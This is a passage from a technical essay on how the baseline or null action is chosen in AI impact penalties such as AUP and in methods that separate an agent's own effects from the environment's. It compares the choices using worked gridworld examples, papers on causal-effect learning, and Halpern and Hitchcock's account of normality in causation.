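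Delivery isn't always the more sensible criterion either. The controllers that translate commands for a robot's motors work rather like scramblers. For example, turning on gravity compensation changes the effect of a zero command on a horizontal pendulum from "fall" to "hold still". If ∅ means zero torque at the motor, doing nothing still lets the pendulum fall. Most operators would presumably prefer ∅ to mean a zero command to the controller, so that an arm that does nothing stays up. Under that definition, an AUP agent with rollouts would get a penalty for turning on gravity compensation, because the formula also counts making ∅ safer as a change.

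### Who does the relabelling

A designer could renumber the cart's actions as the scrambler does, so that 0 means forward, 1 means back and 2 means wait. But the designer can also change ∅ from 0 to 2 in the code. The null action is then still "wait", and every penalty stays the same, as the invariance proof for AUP requires.

When the scrambler renumbers the actions, nobody updates the line that defines ∅ as action 0. Action 0 now moves the cart forward, and waiting is action 2. In effect, the cart's null action has changed from "wait" to "forward", even though the device has only shuffled the actions' names.

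A scrambler with a constant shift would leave empowerment unchanged, because the agent's possible sequences of actions can carry as much information as before. Turner and colleagues criticised empowerment for its sensitivity to how actions are encoded, but AUP with rollouts is the measure that changes under this recoding.

Joosten and Küfer's definition of relabelling doesn't settle who is right about the scrambler, because their processes consist of states, actions, rewards and probabilities and have no null action. Without a null action, every permutation of the actions is a harmless renaming, which is how Armstrong sees his device. If one adds ∅ to the list and requires every relabelling to take the old null action to the new one, the scrambler is not a mere relabelling, as Turner holds, but the device that exchanges only 1 and 2 still is. Two of the six permutations of three actions leave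 ∅ in place, and with the 18 actions of an Atari game, only one permutation in 18 does.

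## Computing the baseline instead of designating it

The scrambler caused trouble because the program defined ∅ as a fixed number. A designer could avoid this by naming no null action and having the program compute what normally happens from the results of all the available actions.

Corcoll and Vicente (2020) took this approach in *Disentangling Causal Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted an agent to explore by trying out changes it can cause, such as moving a box or turning on a light, instead of trying single actions at random. To do this, the agent has to separate the changes it causes from those that would have happened anyway.

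One simple test credits an agent with a result if some other action would have led to a different one. *Did I Do That?*, the follow-up paper by Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), explains why this test gives the agent too much credit. If an agent stands next to a box it could push, the box's position always depends on what the agent does, so the agent would get credit for that position even when it leaves the box alone.

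Corcoll and Vicente reject comparing each action with doing nothing, because doing nothing can have effects too. If an agent stands still while an enemy approaches, it loses health, and they want to count that loss as something the agent caused.

### The most common outcome

Their method describes the state as a list of whole numbers, such as positions and remaining lives. The total effect of action a in state s is the change from s to the next state s′:

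e_t(s, a) = s′ − s.

The part that the agent controls is the difference between this and the most common change, or mode, over all the available actions aᵢ:

e_c(s, a) = e_t(s, a) − mode e_t(s, aᵢ).

Suppose an agent in a gridworld can stay where it is or move up, down, left or right. An enemy is coming from the left, and the agent will lose a life if it stays or moves left. It loses no lives with the other three actions, so the most common change in lives is 0. An agent that stays has therefore caused a change of −1.

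An agent can't try every action in the same situation, so a neural network learns to predict the total effects. The method rounds these predictions to whole numbers before finding the mode. Corcoll and Vicente tested an agent that explored this way in a gridworld with a ball, a chest and a demon that moves by itself. It learned all three tasks, while a DQN agent learned only the two easier ones. This is evidence that effects are useful for exploring, but it doesn't show which baseline is right.

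### Comparing each action with ∅

Wilkins and Stathis call the rejection of a do-nothing action "a conceptual oversight". Their method comes from biology. A person who shakes a branch feels movements they caused, while a person who holds a branch in the wind feels similar movements they didn't cause. The biologist Erich von Holst called the first kind of sensation reafference and the second exafference.

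Let X′(a) be what the agent would observe after action a. If it now observes x, the effect of a is

δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x],

where E stands for the expected value. If the agent tries to move one cell forward, for example, the effect on its position is 1 when the cell ahead is free and 0 when something blocks it. Wilkins and Stathis also define an average effect, δ(a) = E[X′(a)] − E[X′(∅)]. If the cell is free 70% of the time, this average is 0.7, which describes neither case. They consider the average "essentially useless" when effects vary this much.

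If a is ∅, the two terms cancel, so the null action has no effect by definition. The agent that stands still loses a life, but Wilkins and Stathis attribute the loss to the environment. They suggest two natural choices for ∅: the action that uses the least energy or, in video games, the absence of input.

Their program learns the effects as follows:

1. A neural network predicts how the observation would change after ∅. This is the external part.
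2. The same network predicts the change after the action that the agent actually takes.
3. The difference between the two predictions is the agent's own part.
4. The program adds the two parts together, compares the sum with the change that really happened, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

Wilkins and Stathis tested this in three environments and present the results as graphs and images:

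- In a version of CartPole with three actions, a push to the left, no push and a push to the right, ∅ was no push. The program attributed the pull of gravity to the environment and the sudden changes in velocity to the agent.
- In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ∅ left the chicken where it was. The program separated the chicken's movements from those of the cars.
- In a three-dimensional scene, the agent stood on a platform that turned at random, and could turn its view left or right or keep it as it was, which was ∅. When the agent and the platform turned in opposite directions, the two movements partly cancelled out in what the agent saw, but the program still estimated both. The platform's colour indicated which way it would turn next.

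The CartPole result improves on earlier work with a two-legged robot, which learned to predict the effects of its actions while walking on flat ground. The robot's predictions included the effect of gravity, so Wilkins and Stathis expect it would lose its balance on Mars.

However, none of these experiments can show that the choice of ∅ was correct. When the program adds the two parts in step 4, the prediction for ∅ cancels out, leaving only the prediction for the action taken. Training would therefore produce the same network whichever action was labelled ∅. If ∅ had been "push left" instead, the program would have attributed a steady leftward push to the environment and treated "no push" as a push to the right, with the same prediction error. The program identified gravity correctly because Wilkins and Stathis knew which action applied no force.

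The method also needs an accurate prediction for ∅. *Action Forcing* (2026) tests this in models that generate video in response to movement commands. A correct no-op should hold the viewpoint still while the rest of the scene keeps moving. Given stationary commands in 32 scenes, Astra, Yume and WorldCam moved the viewpoint in 75%, 44% and 22% of runs. If such a model supplied the prediction for ∅, its drift would count as a change in the environment.

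### What the choice of baseline changes

For the agent facing the enemy, the two methods give these effects on its lives:

| Action | Change in lives | Effect compared with the most common change | Effect compared with staying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stay | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| left | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| up | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| down | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The last two columns differ by 1 in every row, so moving right is one life better than staying under either method. An agent that picks the action with the best effect would pick the same action under both.

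The baseline matters when a method depends on the size of an effect or on whether there was one. An agent rewarded for causing any change in its number of lives would be rewarded for standing still under one way of setting the baseline and for dodging under the other. AUP is also sensitive to the baseline because its penalty uses absolute differences.

"Oversight" therefore seems too strong a word. Corcoll and colleagues want to attribute a loss of life to the agent if it could easily have avoided it, as people do when they assign blame. Wilkins and Stathis want to know what would change anyway while the agent is idle, which is more useful for an agent trying to keep its balance. But they are right that a null action with no effect isn't a contradiction, because any action has zero effect when compared with itself.

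### Listing "stay" three times

Like the count of actions in Seaquest, the most common outcome survives any renaming of the actions but depends on how often the designer lists each one. Suppose an engineer adds copies of "stay" to the five actions:

| Copies of "stay" in the list | Actions that cost a life | Actions that don't | Most common change | Effect of staying | Effect of moving right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
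| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | tie | undefined | undefined |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

With three copies, losing a life becomes normal, and the effects are the same as those from Wilkins and Stathis's method with "stay" as ∅, although the agent can do exactly what it could before. Wilkins and Stathis's method gives the same effects with one copy or three.

Such duplicates occur in real action lists, for example when several joystick positions do the same thing. A program that compares whole states can find a most common next state only if it keeps these duplicates. If it merged all the actions that lead to the same next state before counting, every next state would occur exactly once and the count would always end in a tie.

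Ties are frequent even without merging. In all three of Wilkins and Stathis's environments, the agent's three actions usually lead to three different results, so no result is more common than the others.

Counting changes to each number in the state separately avoids some of these ties. In open space, one of the five gridworld moves increases the agent's horizontal position, one decreases it, and three leave it unchanged, so the most common change is 0. The same is true of its vertical position, so the baseline is no movement. This works even if the designer removes "stay", because two of the remaining four moves still leave each number unchanged, although no single action can then produce the baseline outcome.

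However, the result now depends on how the designer describes positions. If the state instead records the sum and difference of the two coordinates, which contain the same information, then moving right or up raises the sum by 1, moving left or down lowers it by 1, and staying leaves it unchanged. This makes no change the least common outcome. Counting the numbers separately therefore gives the same result under any renaming of the actions, but not under every renaming of the states.

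### The average outcome

In their follow-up, Corcoll and colleagues replaced the most common change with the average change:

controlled effect of a = change after a − average change over all actions.

Averaging over the actions always gives a baseline. The usual version of CartPole has no null action, but its equal pushes to the left and right average out to no push, which is a sensible baseline. But like the rule of picking the middle move on the conveyor belt, averaging relies on the actions being balanced. In Lunar Lander, the two side engines roughly cancel out, but nothing cancels the main engine, so the baseline is a lander that fires its main engine at a quarter of its usual strength.

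The average also changes how the method assigns blame. Corcoll and colleagues describe an agent near a bomb, which gets hurt if it moves left or does nothing and escapes if it moves right. They treat no change in health as normal, so the agent is to blame for getting hurt but gets no credit for escaping unhurt. This doesn't quite follow from their formula. If these are the only three actions and the bomb costs one point of health, the average change is −2/3. Doing nothing has an effect of −1/3, and escaping has an effect of +2/3. The average can be zero only if no action causes injury or if other actions restore health.

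A neural network with two branches learns the average. The "normal" branch receives only the present observation, and the "controlled" branch also receives the chosen action. Training adjusts both branches so that their outputs add up to the actual change, but it also rewards the normal branch for predicting as much of that change as it can by itself. Since the normal branch doesn't receive the action, its best prediction is the average change over the actions in the training data.

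This makes the baseline depend on which agent collected the data. In several of the experiments, an agent acting at random collected 500,000 steps of data, so an action listed three times would count three times as much. If the data came from a skilled agent that nearly always escaped bombs, escaping would be normal, and an agent that stayed would get almost all the blame for its injury. Corcoll and colleagues note that reinforcement learning already uses a comparison of this kind, called the advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus the value the agent expects from following its usual policy.

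The network was good at picking out what the agent controlled on the screen. It distinguished the agent from a spider that moved by itself, and it detected boxes that the agent pushed and distant lights that it switched on. A rival method, which predicts the agent's action from what changed, was right 88% of the time in the spider game but couldn't pick out the agent's pixels. These tests mostly concern movements that both sides of the dispute would attribute to the agent. An agent that stands still in front of an enemy would be a harder test.

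### Normality in causal models

Corcoll and Vicente took the idea of comparing what happened with what normally happens from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock study how people decide whether one particular event caused another, and argue that facts about what depends on what are not enough to settle the question.

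The argument uses pairs of stories with the same structure. In one story, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would have been enough to burn it down. In the other, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim survives, and either the assassin's decision or the antidote alone would have been enough.

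| | Forest | Coffee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = 1 | lightning strikes | the assassin adds no poison |
| B = 1 | the arsonist drops a match | the bodyguard adds the antidote |
| Outcome = 1 | the forest burns | the victim survives |
| Equation | outcome = max(A, B) | outcome = max(A, B) |
| Did B cause the outcome? | yes | most people say no |

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had earlier proposed a definition of causation. Roughly, B is a cause if it would make a difference to the outcome if certain other facts were different. The match would have determined whether the forest burned if there had been no lightning, and the antidote would have determined whether the victim survived if the coffee had been poisoned. The definition therefore counts both the match and the antidote as causes, and any definition that uses only the equations must treat them alike.

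Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to add a ranking of how normal different situations are. An imagined situation now counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened:

- In the forest, the imagined situation has neither lightning nor a match. This is more normal than having both, so the match still counts as a cause.
- In the coffee story, the imagined situation has poison and no antidote. Poison is unusual, but so is the antidote in the actual situation. Each situation has an unusual feature that the other lacks, and by Halpern and Hitchcock's guideline, neither is then at least as normal as the other. The antidote therefore doesn't count as a cause.

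If the story took place at a royal court where someone poisoned the coffee every day, the equations would be the same, but the imagined situation would be the normal one and the antidote would count.

A similar disagreement arises over omissions. A homeowner's flowers die in hot weather while the owner is away, and a neighbour could have watered them but didn't. Some philosophers hold that omissions like this are never causes, and others that they are. Sarah McGrath thinks it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water them. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent all of these views by changing the ranking.

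The drawback of this flexibility is that someone has to justify the ranking. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock accept that adding defaults makes a model harder to justify. They hold that the world determines the equations once the modeller has chosen the variables, but that the choice of variables is partly subjective. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) therefore keeps the equations and the ranking separate, in reply to a proposal to merge them. A Markov decision process with a null action has a similar division between the transition probabilities and ∅.

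A ranking isn't arbitrary either, since a lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm has to defend the defaults behind that claim. Halpern and Hitchcock mention two ways of choosing defaults that don't rely on moral rules or customs. One treats a system's state at some starting time as its default. The other uses how the system would develop if nothing disturbed it, as a moving body in Newton's physics keeps its speed and direction. These resemble the starting-state and inaction baselines for impact penalties.

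Corcoll and Vicente's count of actions doesn't quite measure normality in Halpern and Hitchcock's sense, in which "normal" can mean frequent, typical of a kind of thing, or in line with a rule. If the neighbour has promised to water the flowers and does so every day, watering them is normal and failing to do so is not, even though most of the things the neighbour could do in an afternoon don't involve watering flowers. Counting the available options is closer to Bennett's method of measuring possible movements than to recording what usually happens.

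### The golf clubs

Definitions of harm need a default for the same reason. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) discuss an example in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that would have made him happier. If harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, Alice has harmed Bob, although most people would say she merely failed to benefit him.

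Richens and colleagues compare the result of an action with the result of a default action. If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, keeping them does Bob no harm. But if Alice runs a shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. The default depends on who is entitled to the clubs, since Alice makes the same movements in both cases and Bob ends up without clubs in both.

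### AUP without a null action

The standard version of AUP needs a designated ∅, as do some later methods. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) measures an action's side effects by how far the action lowers various Q-values compared with ∅.

Eresheim, Kovac and Adrowitzer (2023), in *Standing Still Is Not an Option*, object that relying on a no-op limits AUP to tasks in which doing nothing for one step is a valuable option. They introduce four baselines that don't use a no-op, test all of them on several AI safety gridworlds, and report that they extend AUP to a broader range of tasks with only small losses in performance.

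That is useful for an environment like Leike and colleagues' original gridworlds, where every action is a move. But any replacement must still provide something to compare actions with. One simple possibility is the average Q-value over all actions, as in the follow-up by Corcoll and colleagues.

Take again the invented car that can wait, brake or steer. It waited when ∅ was "wait" and steered when ∅ was "brake". Its Q-values for reaching the town are 10, 6 and 7, which average 7.67, and those for the shop are 10, 12 and 11, which average 11. Steering is closest to these averages and also has the highest task reward, so the car steers. But the result changes if the designer lists "wait" more often:

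| Copies of "wait" | Adjusted reward for waiting | For braking | For steering | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.029 | −0.143 | 0.214 | steer |
| 7 | 0.093 | −0.250 | 0.102 | steer |
| 8 | 0.099 | −0.255 | 0.097 | wait |

Each extra copy of the "wait" action moves the average closer to the Q-values for waiting, so with enough copies, the car behaves as if someone had designated "wait" as ∅. The designer no longer chooses a null action but still influences the baseline through the length and contents of the action list.

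If the baseline is an average, there is also no obvious action to repeat in the rollouts that AUP needs in the Correction gridworld. A designer could use random actions instead, but those might disable the off-switch.

### An agent that was never switched on

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) had earlier proposed penalising an AI system for the difference between the world in which people switch it on and the world in which they don't. The system never chooses an action in the second world, so the designer can list the actions in any order, duplicate them or leave out the no-op without changing the baseline.

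This seems to me the best candidate for a baseline that doesn't depend on the interface. It also fits a common view that a machine nobody has switched on isn't responsible for what happens.

Computing the baseline is difficult because it requires saying what the world would be like without the agent. Suppose a swimming pool buys a lifeguard robot, and the robot does nothing while a swimmer drowns. If the pool would otherwise have had no lifeguard, the swimmer would have drowned anyway and the robot had no effect. If the pool would have hired a person who would have saved the swimmer, the death counts as an effect of the robot. Which case applies depends on what the pool's managers would have done without the robot and whether they would have known in advance that they wouldn't have one, not on any fact about the robot's controls. If the robot unexpectedly failed to start on a busy morning,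 the pool would be left unguarded, but managers who had never bought a robot would have had time to hire a person.

One also has to decide whether the baseline includes the agent's body. Even an idle agent affects the board in SafeLife, and a switched-off robot can block a corridor.

Some researchers use a related baseline to judge how well a system performs. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes two models of excessive optimisation that measure performance relative to no optimisation. It distinguishes this use of a baseline from the one in side-effects research, where baselines measure an agent's impact and constrain its behaviour. A world without the lifeguard robot could be a reasonable standard for deciding whether the robot was worth buying, but a bad one for deciding whether it should have jumped in.

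### Following a default policy

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq et al., 2022) adds a "lazy" action to the ordinary ones. When the agent chooses it, a default policy supplied by the designer picks an ordinary action, so the agent can be idle while the environment is still being controlled. When the agent picks an ordinary action itself, it receives a fixed penalty. It therefore learns to take over only when doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes, which also shows an observer which decisions matter.

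A car whose default policy follows the road wouldn't crash when its agent is idle, and a submarine's default policy could make it surface whenever its oxygen ran low. The lazy action is easy to identify in the action list because it is the only one that hands the decision to the default policy, but its effect depends entirely on that policy.

Take the leaky tank when it is half full. The Q-value of the low setting is 10, and those of off and high are both 9. Suppose the agent has to pay 0.5 to choose a setting itself, and for simplicity that this applies only to the present minute. If the agent takes over, it chooses low, for a value of 9.5. Its decision depends on the default policy as follows:

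| Default policy | Value of being lazy | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always off | 9 | takes over |
| always low | 10 | stays lazy |
| one of the three settings at random | 9.33 | takes over |
| random, with "low" listed ten times | 9.83 | stays lazy |

A policy that always chooses "low" behaves the same however many names that setting has, but a random policy chooses a setting more often if it is listed under several names. If the random policy is the baseline, a designer who removes duplicate names might mean only to tidy the list, but would also change when the agent chooses to act.
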